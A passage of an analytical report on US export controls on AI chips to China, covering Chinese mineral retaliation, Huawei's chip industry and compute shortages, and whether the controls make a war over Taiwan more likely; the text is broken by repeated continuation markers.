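However, China mostly won relief from recent restrictions. The United States had imposed the software restrictions, the H20 licence requirement and the subsidiaries rule only weeks or months before it gave them up. The H200 decision went further by relaxing a control on a chip well above the earlier limits. It came soon after the Busan truce, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so it is difficult to say how much Chinese pressure contributed. Access also remained limited after the decision. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

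The case for a spiral rests on how much each round has added to China's controls. China began in 2023 by restricting two minor metals. By October 2025 it had claimed authority over foreign products that contained traces of its rare earths, and in 2026 it tightened its controls on drones and announced new ones on robots. When the two sides agree to stop, they suspend their newest measures and leave the older ones in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the November extension did not end China's system of mineral controls, and that the general licensing requirements remained.

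China's success at bargaining may lead to further escalation. After restricting rare earths proved so effective, China had good reason to look for other products on which its rivals depend. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University thinks it is doing this systematically, which would mean that some of its new controls would have come even without a new American provocation. The United States has responded by looking for other suppliers. On 17 November, the day China threatened countermeasures, Trump was in Manila promoting mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan.

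The chip controls caused only part of this retaliation. They very probably led to the minerals ban of December 2024, and perhaps to the Micron restrictions and the earlier licences. But China introduced the rare earth licences of April 2025 in response to tariffs, and the measures of August 2026 in response to the telecoms regulator. The October 2025 controls followed an export rule that covered far more than chips. China had also shown before 2022 that it was willing to restrict minerals to put pressure on other countries. It held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute at sea, and it passed a general export control law in 2020. Even without the chip controls, Trump's tariffs would probably have led China to restrict rare earths.

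Bargaining explains the last few weeks better than automatic retaliation does. If retaliation were close to automatic, China should have restored the ban after losing up to a third of its expected computing power, especially since doing so needed no new decision. But a bargain also needs an assurance, and the November rule weakened the assurance China thought it had. If Chinese leaders conclude that supplying minerals only delays the next chip rule, they will have less reason to extend the suspension again in January.

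## Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry?

China's retaliation has varied with the trade talks, but its effort to replace American chips has continued through every truce. The controls have very probably strengthened that effort. Results have come more slowly. Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips, their best chips trail Nvidia's, and Chinese AI developers are short of computing power. China set out to make its own chips years before 2022, so some of its progress would have happened without the controls.

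### How a cutoff can help the target's industry

A new chipmaker struggles to find customers because its first chips are slower than foreign ones and programmers have written their software for the established brand. When a cutoff removes the foreign competitor, companies that would not have considered the domestic chip order it, and the maker can spend the revenue on developing a better one. Companies that can still import may also buy some domestic chips in case the next rule stops the imports. A government also finds it easier to justify subsidies for a weaker domestic industry when foreign supplies may be cut off.

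CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese buyers of the simpler chips that go into cars and appliances switching to domestic suppliers, both as a hedge against new controls and because officials press them to. They are also switching because the domestic chips have become more competitive, which might have happened without any controls.

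Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why a country might start replacing an import before it is cut off. In their model, a powerful country supplies an input and threatens to withdraw it unless others do as it asks. It can demand more from countries that would suffer more without the input. Each country therefore subsidises a substitute at home and restricts the import, even if the substitute is worse. The substitute then improves as more firms use it, which weakens the threat further. In the simplest version, every country stops importing the input entirely, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had made threats. The powerful country would keep more of its leverage if it could commit to using that leverage sparingly.

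Leverage disappears fastest at the start. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, use a formula in which the target's percentage loss from a cutoff is proportional to

−*Ω* ln(1 − *ω*) / (*σ* − 1)

Here *Ω* is the share of the target's spending that goes on the input, *ω* is the share of that input the sender controls, and *σ*, which is greater than 1, measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Suppose that *Ω* is 0.1, *σ* is 3 and the constant of proportionality is 1. If the sender controls 95 percent of the supply, a cutoff costs the target 15 percent. At 85 percent it costs 9.5 percent, and at 50 percent it costs 3.5 percent. The sender loses as much leverage when its share falls from 95 to 85 percent as when it falls from 85 to 55 percent.

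Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95 percent of China's market for advanced AI chips. CSIS reports a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese firms will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. By the formula, that would remove more than three-quarters of the American leverage.

This estimate is probably too large. The formula assumes that Nvidia's chips are equally easy to replace for every purpose, but Chinese laboratories still depend on them to train their best models. Market share can also rise without any growth in domestic production. If China buys 20 domestic chips and 80 imported ones, and a ban cuts the imports to 20, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent.

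The model also describes a sender that wants concessions. The American controls are a form of denial, so the United States has already given up much of the trade that would give it leverage. The controls' success depends on how much computing power China ends up with.

### What China had already planned

China's government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for China to supply 40 percent of its own core components by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy* notes that by late 2015 the US Chamber of Commerce had translated the "Green Book", the planning document with the detailed targets. American officials therefore knew about these goals seven years before they restricted AI chips.

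A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The third is as large as the first two combined. But the funds were already growing before October 2022, since the second was almost 50% larger than the first.

The earlier growth is also an imperfect measure of what China would have done without U.S. restrictions. The United States briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted its larger rival Huawei in May 2019, five months before the second fund opened. A comparison of China before and after October 2022 therefore leaves out the effects of these earlier restrictions.

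The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. But RAND, an American research institute, finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since they peaked around 2022, because local governments have less money. It expects the government to keep its deficit roughly steady as a share of the economy. These figures cover industry as a whole, so spending on chips may have grown while other industries got less. Still, unlike Germany in 1936, China has not put its whole economy on a crash programme.

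The clearest change since 2022 is in what private companies want to buy. Officials could set targets in 2015, but internet companies had no commercial reason to choose slower chips with worse software until the controls gave them one. Investors also seem to expect the controls to increase demand for Chinese chips. The day after the United States released its November 2026 rule on rented chips, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Business Times, that China wants to stop relying on the United States within two to three years and that "the timeline has accelerated but hasn't changed."

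### Huawei's chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. It plans further generations for 2028 and 2029, and expects each generation to have roughly twice the computing power of the one before. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company will soon be able to link up to 100,000 chips in a cluster, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

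Huawei has real customers for its AI chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of the current Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of its older 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A full-sized 910C super-node holds 384 chips, so this could be around 400,000 chips, each weaker than Nvidia's H100. That is small beside the Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million H100s for all of China, but it excludes the chips Huawei sells in ordinary servers.

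Launch dates are a poor guide to how many chips a factory can deliver. In late 2025 Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. Some of its earlier chips used silicon that a company acting for Huawei had ordered from TSMC in Taiwan, so they were not entirely Chinese. Huawei still faces production bottlenecks, and The Straits Times reports that China's leading laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

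#### Memory

One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Since the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought more of this memory through unofficial channels, often at several times the price buyers elsewhere pay.

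Chinese AI chips had become much more expensive by September 2026. Huawei's list price for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in less than two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), which draws on Reuters. At that price, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost about $6 billion, including $1 billion to $2 billion from the increase, though large buyers probably pay less than the list price. The controls only partly explain the increase, because memory is scarce worldwide.

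China responded by making more memory at home. Huawei says that the 950 series uses high-bandwidth memory of its own design, but it doesn't say where or how that memory is made. The Russian technology site CNews reports that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had tested an advanced type called HBM3 and planned to start producing it in 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022.

#### Lithography

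The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch government has kept ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, from selling them to China since 2019. SMIC uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. By 2023 it was making a fairly advanced processor for Huawei's phones this way.

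Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine by early that year that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The controls of October 2022 cannot have started this effort, because China had lost access to EUV three years earlier. But they gave China more reason to hurry, because they stopped Chinese companies from buying the finished chips abroad.

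### What Chinese AI developers can do with less

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a sample of known AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The controls do not explain all of that gap, because American companies also have much more money to spend.

Even so, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many people took the model as proof that the controls had failed. In early assessments, it was level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argued that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate. The company had written its own software, Mooncake, because it did not have enough chips.

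Shortages probably make engineers use chips more carefully. But an American laboratory can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips, so efficiency alone does not let Chinese laboratories catch up. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credits Moonshot's talent with making up for much of its shortage, but points out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Gaps in the controls may therefore have helped Moonshot build Kimi K3 as much as efficiency did.

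The shortage is most visible once a model has users. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within two days of launching Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. It had similar trouble a year earlier, when users complained that Kimi K2 was slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage also helps explain why Chinese companies let anyone download their models. If DeepSeek can't buy enough Nvidia chips, foreign hosting companies can run its models on theirs.

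Developers have become more pessimistic since the November rule on rented chips. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing power, and capacity within China could not fully replace it, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship model might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Z.AI had hoped to release a large new model by the end of 2026 but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

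These forecasts come from unnamed people and, in Moonshot's case, assume a complete loss of access. The chip rules are also only one cause of delay. Chinese developers have reportedly relied on distillation, training a model on a more capable one's answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best American ones, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. The lack of chips and the blocking of distillation would both contribute to the wider gap.

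The same shortages are sending customers to Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot plans to ask them about training on their processors, though it is also trying to rent chips in Europe. DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Rewriting the software is expensive, and a company that has done it has less reason to return to Nvidia. The controls can therefore delay Chinese models now but strengthen Chinese chipmakers later.

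### What restricted firms did

Studies of individual firms come closer to isolating the effect of the controls. The most careful of these, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses a 2007 American rule that restricted goods with possible military uses. Officials listed 77 product categories, then removed 18 before the rule took effect. The paper compares two groups of Chinese firms before and after the rule: those that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories, and those that had imported goods only in the 18 that were removed.

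Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent from their earlier average, and those from the world as a whole fell by 55 percent, so other countries did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods, from a low starting point, but not significantly more patents on anything else.

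Officials did not choose the 18 categories at random, because they removed goods that were less useful to the military, that American firms exported less or that buyers could find elsewhere. China's government may have been supporting research on goods with more military use even without the controls. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they matched firms with similar characteristics, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

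*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese companies blacklisted by the United States replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already supplied them also earned more. The controls cut the American suppliers' revenue by 8.6 percent and their total market value by about $130 billion.

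Blacklisted companies seem to put more effort into research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, estimate that being blacklisted raises a company's research intensity by 16.6 percent in the following year. If they measure intensity as research spending divided by sales, as is usual, a 14 percent fall in sales would produce the same increase without any extra research. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues avoid this problem by using language models to search company statements and analysts' reports for firms that say they are increasing research because of export controls. Among Chinese firms that discuss the controls, those subject to them are about 25 percentage points more likely to say so. Chinese executives may want to please their government, but the analysts' reports give similar results.

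More research does not always lead to more inventions. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar ones from a sample of about 28,000. After being blacklisted, the firms filed fewer patents, and the quality of those patents fell, measured by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. It was smaller among firms that already had many patents.

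This seems to contradict the study of the 2007 rule, but the restrictions were different. A ban on a product gives a firm something specific to replace, while a blacklisting may also drive away its research partners. Chinese suppliers gained in both studies. In the World Bank study, Chinese firms whose technology fed into the restricted fields filed slightly more patents. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study of US–China trade networks, finds that Chinese suppliers' shares rose by about 3.5 percent when the United States blacklisted their customers, while American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.9 percent. So a blacklisting can help a company's Chinese suppliers even if it hurts the company.

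Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress, especially where officials reward companies for filing them. Xiong and Chen argue that Chinese high-tech firms' patenting surged under the controls, but that their profits from it and their technical independence remained limited. Nearly all of this evidence concerns firms that lost components or partners before October 2022. It makes it more likely that the controls have sped up China's chip industry, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

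### Would selling older chips keep China dependent?

If a cutoff helps Chinese chipmakers, the United States could try to deprive them of customers by selling China chips a generation or so behind the best. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (Balbontin, 2026) argues that staying in the market gives American technology companies money to spend on research and leaves Chinese competitors with less revenue and less influence over the technology that others adopt.

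The drawback of loosening the controls is that China gets more computing power now. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the latest loosening reduced the performance gap between the best chip and the best one available to restricted countries from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that Nvidia's chips double in speed about every 1.43 years on a common measure. At that rate, the loosening shortened the lag from about six and a half years to two and a half.

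Selling Nvidia chips to China would slow Chinese chipmakers much more if they had spare capacity, which may be years away. In the autumn of 2026 they were raising prices and struggling to make enough chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. It might still lower Huawei's prices and profits, and it would give developers less reason to rewrite their software for Chinese chips.

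The plan also depends on China's cooperation. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that month to question it about security flaws in the chip, and in August they discouraged companies from buying it. They reportedly found Lutnick's remark insulting. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another weakened Nvidia chip.

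China was less consistent about the much better H200. In January 2026 customs officials reportedly began to turn the chips away, but later that month the government approved several hundred thousand for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It seems to have wanted enough imports to keep its AI companies competitive, but not so many that the companies lost interest in Huawei's chips.

This is close to what Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger would predict for a country that expects coercion. In 2025 Chinese officials saw the United States ban the H20 and allow it again within three months, so they had little reason to expect a steady supply. If the United States had offered older chips before 2022 and kept to that offer, China might have stayed dependent for longer. China now has good reason to protect its chipmakers whether or not the United States sells it chips.

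### Industry and arms

A faster chip programme does not in itself show that China is preparing for war. The programme has goals for market share and technology but no deadline for the army to be ready for war, as Germany's Four-Year Plan had, and most of its known customers are internet companies and AI developers. China was modernising its armed forces long before the chip controls, so a growing defence budget would not show that the controls had caused the growth.

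China's chip factories can still supply both its weapons and its military AI. Most weapons use older types of chips, and CSIS reports that China now has about half the world's capacity to make them. Military AI needs better chips, but probably not very many. If it needed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, that would be about 1 percent of China's computing power in 2026, and the government could reserve that much even if companies were short of chips. A shortage would therefore affect civilian AI developers long before it affected the armed forces.

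The 2007 rule is a warning, because Chinese suppliers' patents surged in the technologies it was meant to keep from China's military. Patents don't show whether China's weapons improved. But if Chinese factories eventually make good AI chips in large numbers, China's armed forces will have a supply that the United States cannot cut off by refusing a licence.

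## Do the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

TSMC makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips, and its main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. If the chip controls ever lead to armed escalation, Taiwan is the most likely place for it. China's claim is much older than the chip industry, so hardly anyone argues that the controls alone would cause a war there. The dispute is over whether the controls make China more ready to fight, or likely to fight sooner.

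People who think the controls make a war more likely may have any of three reasons in mind, and they often don't distinguish between them. China might invade to seize the chip factories for its own use. It might attack to stop the United States from getting the chips. Or it might have less to lose from a war, because the controls have already taken away much of what a war would. A policy that weakens one of these reasons can strengthen another.

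### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan have long believed that the island's chip industry is a "silicon shield" that protects it, because an attack would disrupt supplies that everyone needs. According to McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, the idea began as a comparison with Kuwait, whose oil the United States had fought to protect. By 2021 China depended on Taiwan's chips too, so the shield could make China afraid to attack as well as make the United States willing to intervene.

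The controls have weakened the first of these effects. Chinese companies can no longer freely buy TSMC's best chips, so they would lose less if its factories stopped. American companies still need those factories, but TSMC is spending $265 billion on plants in the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

Commentators disagree about how those plants will affect the shield. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) expect the United States to become less willing to defend Taiwan once it can make enough chips at home. Goldstein (2026) fears in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the investment will give Americans a larger stake in TSMC and help draw them into a war with China. Pham and Scholten are probably right in the long run, since a plant in Arizona that no longer needed Taiwan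 could keep working through a war, but no American plant is that independent yet.

### Seizing the factories

Copeland applied his theory of trade expectations to Taiwan in August 2022. He argued that China needs the most advanced chips to catch up with the United States, and that only Taiwan could make them in large numbers at high quality. If Chinese leaders suspected that Washington was about to cut them off, they would foresee long-term decline, as Japan's leaders had in 1941, and might decide to take the island while they could. To show that this was plausible, he cited a prominent Chinese economist who had said in June that China should take Taiwan's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

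The political scientist Graham Allison compared chips with oil before Copeland did. In June 2020, after the United States had barred chipmakers from supplying Huawei, he asked in The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* whether China might respond by seizing TSMC. After consulting people in the industry, he thought this could give China one or two years to develop its own chips. He considered an attack possible but unlikely, partly because he expected the United States not to enforce the ban fully. The United States did enforce it, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, and China did not attack. The investor Ray Dalio made the same comparison in October 2023, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*).

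Copeland also suggested that Washington avoid the danger by assuring Beijing that it would still receive chips from Taiwan, even if it could not have the Dutch machines needed to make them. About six weeks later, the United States restricted both the chips and the machines.

The economist was Chen Wenling, whom McKinney describes as a former director of the research office of China's State Council. Chen said "we must seize TSMC" if China faced sanctions on the scale of those against Russia, which would be far broader than the chip controls. McKinney also quotes a popular columnist who called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard" for China's economy. He concedes that such remarks do not settle the matter. They show that some influential Chinese writers have considered the factories a prize, but not that China's leaders do.

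The main objection is that a captured TSMC would be nearly worthless. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. TSMC could lose its American software, Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines, which depend on German lasers and optics. A sudden shutdown could also damage equipment that would take months or years to repair, and many of the engineers might leave or refuse to work. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, writes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that even undamaged factories would struggle to produce much without the parts and services that foreign companies provide every day.

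In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could also disable its most advanced machines remotely. McKinney welcomes this but doubts it would be reliable in a war, because China could cut Taiwan's fifteen fibre-optic internet cables before the signal was sent. He also thinks Chinese engineers would eventually get captured factories working well enough, as they have done with older lithography machines.

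He may be right about the engineers, but the delay would make capturing the factories much less attractive. If China needed five years to restart a captured factory, it might do just as well by spending those years developing its own machines, without fighting a war. McCallion points out that China keeps investing in self-sufficiency and recruiting Taiwanese engineers, which suggests that it does not expect to gain the industry by conquest soon.

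### Denying the chips to the United States

An attacker who only wants to keep the chips from someone else does not need working factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, describe how China might come to attack for this reason. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI.
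2. The American lead depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
3. The controls keep China from getting enough of these chips, so it has less to lose than the United States if production stops.
4. A war would stop production, and the United States could not replace it for years.
5. TSMC's foreign plants will gradually reduce American dependence on Taiwan, so an attack would do the most damage if it came soon.

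The second and fourth steps are fairly well supported. The study that McCallion cites estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to achieve any real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, because some chips made in Arizona still have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, which joins processors to their memory.

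The third step leaves out much of what China would lose. TSMC also makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, smuggle in or buy under licence. A war would probably end all of that trade and cut off the foreign memory chips that Huawei's suppliers still seek.

Nor would stopping production take away the chips that American companies already have. By the estimate that Pham and Scholten cite, the United States has about five times as much high-end AI computing power as China. Suppose that a war stopped American growth completely while China's computing power kept growing by 30 percent a year, about the rate it could expect in 2027 without rented chips. The time it would need to catch up is

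ln(5) / ln(1.3) ≈ 6 years

Even this assumes too much in China's favor, because American companies could still buy some chips from Samsung, from Intel and from TSMC's plants in Arizona. An attack to deny chips would therefore slow the United States well before it put China ahead, and China would have to think that slowing the United States was worth a war.

The first step is the most doubtful. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that China's leaders may think the most ambitious American predictions about AI are hype, and that China seems more interested in applying AI in areas such as robotics. They also expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan.

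Still, this is the most worrying of the three motives, because the usual remedies for the others do not help. In 2021 McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip machinery if China invaded. That threat would discourage an attacker who wanted the factories, but one who wanted to deprive the United States of chips would welcome the destruction. China could also stop the factories without invading, through a long blockade, because Taiwan depends on ships for its fuel and food. A blockade would be more useful for denying the chips to others than for acquiring them.

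### Having less to lose

Pham and Scholten argue that China depends on machines, software and materials that it can neither make nor capture, and that it would lose them if it attacked Taiwan. They call this network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. In their view, export controls force China to find replacements in peacetime. Once it has them, the threat to cut off supplies in a war is a weaker deterrent, as McKinney also argues.

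This effect is real but probably small so far, because chips are only part of what China would lose. McCallion cites a 2016 RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent. China also imports many ordinary chips that the controls don't cover. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* put China's chip imports at more than $400 billion a year in 2023. A government willing to risk losing a quarter of its economy is unlikely to hold back for fear of losing AI chips.

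McCallion poses a dilemma for believers in the silicon shield. If losing chips is enough to deter China, it will wait until it can supply itself, but if it is willing to fight the United States, losing chips will not stop it. The first possibility offers supporters of the controls only limited comfort, because it implies that China would not have to wait as long if it became self-sufficient sooner.

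#### Could controls prolong dependence?

Pottinger agrees that dependence could restrain China, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He wants to preserve that dependence by keeping China from acquiring the tools to make its own chips. He compares this to stopping China from becoming OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, rather than cutting off its oil. He would allow China to buy most chips, except those for advanced weapons and surveillance, but would restrict chipmaking machines, even those for older kinds of chips.

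Like Pottinger, Copeland wanted to keep selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them, but Copeland was worried about provoking Beijing, while Pottinger wanted to constrain it. The actual controls have restricted both chips and machines. The chip restrictions reduce China's dependence on foreign chips by sending customers to Huawei, while the machine restrictions prolong it by limiting Huawei's output. Chinese factories still cannot meet demand, so the second effect may be larger for now.

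But dependence does not always restrain a government. Japan depended heavily on American oil, which is why losing it seemed so dangerous. By Copeland's theory, China will be cautious if it expects to keep receiving chips and alarmed if it does not, however much it depends on them. This is a problem for Pottinger's plan, because China has reason to doubt suppliers who openly mean to keep it dependent. Copeland proposes a milder version, but admits that Xi would object to it for the same reason. Copeland saw some evidence of caution after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China fired missiles and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm products, but left the chip trade alone.

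Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. Their argument depends on the assumption that the danger of war is spread over many years. They concede that a technological lead now could be worth more than China's dependence later if the danger were concentrated in the next two or three years. They add that the United States has not enforced its controls consistently enough to get the full benefit of that lead.

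### How far do chips resemble oil?

The analogy with 1941 is much weaker on some points than on others.

| | Oil for Japan, 1941 | AI chips for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share cut off | Nearly all imports, which had supplied about 90 percent of Japan's oil | The best AI chips and the tools to make them, but not most other chips |
| Reserves | 18 to 24 months of oil at normal rates | Roughly 3.6 million H100 equivalents inside China |
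| Time until military weakness | Less than a year, by one official forecast | No clear date |
| Would conquest restore supply? | Yes, if tankers could bring the oil home | Not for years, if ever |
| Substitutes | Very few | Huawei's chips, smuggling, renting and more efficient software |
| Terms for relief | Leave China and Indochina and abandon the alliance with Germany | None stated, though trade talks have brought some relief |
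| Nuclear weapons | None | Both sides have them |

Reserves may be the most important difference. A ship can burn its oil only once, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. The figure for China comes from the Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If 10 percent of China's chips failed each year and it could not replace any, it would still have 73 percent after three years. In 1941 Japan expected to run out of oil within three years.

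China could still fall behind without losing any computing power. If its computing power grew by 30 percent a year and America's doubled each year, an American lead of five to one would become about 18 to one in three years. That would hurt Chinese AI companies, but China's ships could still sail, and the armed forces could have first claim on the chips they needed.

Washington has set no terms for lifting the controls, so China cannot end the cutoff by complying, which seems to support the analogy with Japan. But Washington has also not demanded anything as painful as withdrawal from a war. China has won some concessions by restricting mineral exports, leverage that Japan did not have.

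China has not behaved like a country desperate for supplies. It has turned away some of the Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell it, which a government expecting to go to war over chips would be very unlikely to do. Japan, by contrast, was still asking for oil a month before Pearl Harbor.

Nuclear weapons make attacking American forces far more dangerous for China than it was for Japan. They may protect Taiwan less, since China could hope that the United States would stay out to avoid a nuclear war. *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) reports that American agencies expect China to keep expanding and diversifying its nuclear forces, which may strengthen that hope.

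#### Delay

The chip controls are a slow cutoff, the kind that is more dangerous in the preventive war model. They limit what China can add each year, and any effect on its weapons might not appear until the 2030s. If Chinese leaders thought they were losing their ability to take Taiwan, they would have a reason to hurry and the means to act.

Most of the evidence suggests that China's leaders expect their position to improve. Japan's planners expected their navy to fall far behind the American one within three years, whereas China's position in Asia has been improving. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores the overall power of countries in the region. In November 2026 it put the United States only 5.3 points ahead of China out of 100, the smallest gap since the index began in 2018, according to The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia's power balance*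 (2026). The institute's researchers attributed the change more to American mistakes, including the war with Iran, than to Chinese advances. In 2026 the Toda Peace Institute published an argument that a weaker United States threatens China less and so gives it less reason to attack Taiwan preventively.

TSMC's construction of plants abroad creates the time pressure most like that of Japan's shrinking stockpile, because each new plant reduces the damage that an attack on Taiwan would do to American AI. But this is a reason to attack sooner only for an attacker who wants to deny chips to the United States. The opportunity will also probably last several more years, whereas Japan had a few months.

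### What Beijing seems to weigh

China's reasons for attacking or holding back seem to be mainly political and military. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, said in March that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed date for unification. It expected them to consider how ready their armed forces were, what Taiwan did and whether the United States would intervene. It discussed how a war would disrupt the supply of chips but did not describe chips as a reason for one.

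The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that by October American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Xi's purges had left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Some Chinese officials also hoped that Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* summarises a report in which David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer, lists six possible reasons why China has not used force. They include a preference for peaceful unification, a belief that time is on China's side, doubts about the army and the risk of American intervention, but not dependence on chips.

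CFR concludes that Taiwan's chip industry would make a war more damaging but does not protect the island from attack. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack, whatever happened to its own economy. McKinney replies that other considerations can still matter even though China's motive is old. China has wanted Taiwan for more than 75 years but has held off invading because the likely losses seemed too great. Anything that changes those likely losses, including chips, could affect its decision.

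McKinney's point shows that the controls could affect China's decision whether to attack, and CFR's shows that their effect is probably small compared with the political stakes. A small effect could change that decision only if Chinese leaders were already close to attacking for other reasons.

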